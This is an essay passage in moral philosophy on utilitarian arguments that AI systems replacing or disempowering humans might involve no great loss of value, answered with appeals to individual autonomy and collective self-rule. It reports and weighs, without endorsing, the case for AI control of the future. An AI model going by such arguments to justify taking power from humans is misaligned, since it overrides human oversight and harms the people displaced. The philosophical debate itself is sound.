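In debates about whether to delay AI, some utilitarians have recently argued that AI could come to control the future without any great loss of value. If an asteroid destroyed all complex life, nobody would be left to enjoy anything, but if AI systems replaced or disempowered humans, civilisation could continue, with AI minds whose lives might be as worthwhile as ours. They compare this to each human generation dying and leaving the world to people with different values. They still think it would be terrible for the people alive at the time if AI systems killed them. But they regard preferring the human species for its own sake as arbitrary, much like preferring North American values over everyone else's.

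One objection is that AI systems might have no experiences, or might care about nothing worthwhile. Defenders of the argument reply that we know too little to assume that an AI civilisation would be worse rather than better. But we already know that humans are conscious, so the two cases aren't equally uncertain. It would make sense to find out more before doing anything irreversible. Still, if AI minds turned out to have good lives, someone who cared only about total welfare would have no further objection to their being in charge.

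A strict utilitarian who argues this way could not give individual autonomy final value, though they could still support protecting it where that is useful. But someone might accept the complaint about species without accepting utilitarianism. They could hold that value belongs to individuals and not to species, and that running one's own life is part of what makes an individual's life go well. This would be consistent, because partiality to *Homo sapiens* doesn't explain why people think Marta should choose her own career.

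However, they would have to apply the value impartially. If AI systems had lives of their own to run, their autonomy would count too. So would the autonomy of people alive now, which would rule out forcing them from their homes or work to make room for a more valuable civilisation. They also couldn't dismiss the wish for human self-rule as a craving for control, since that would cast doubt on individual autonomy again. They would have to argue instead that the wish arbitrarily favours humans.

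Some defenders of collective self-authorship can answer that charge by claiming that any community able to govern itself should run its own affairs, including a community of AI systems that humans wanted to rule over. They don't have to claim that humans deserve to run the galaxy or that human values are better than any others.
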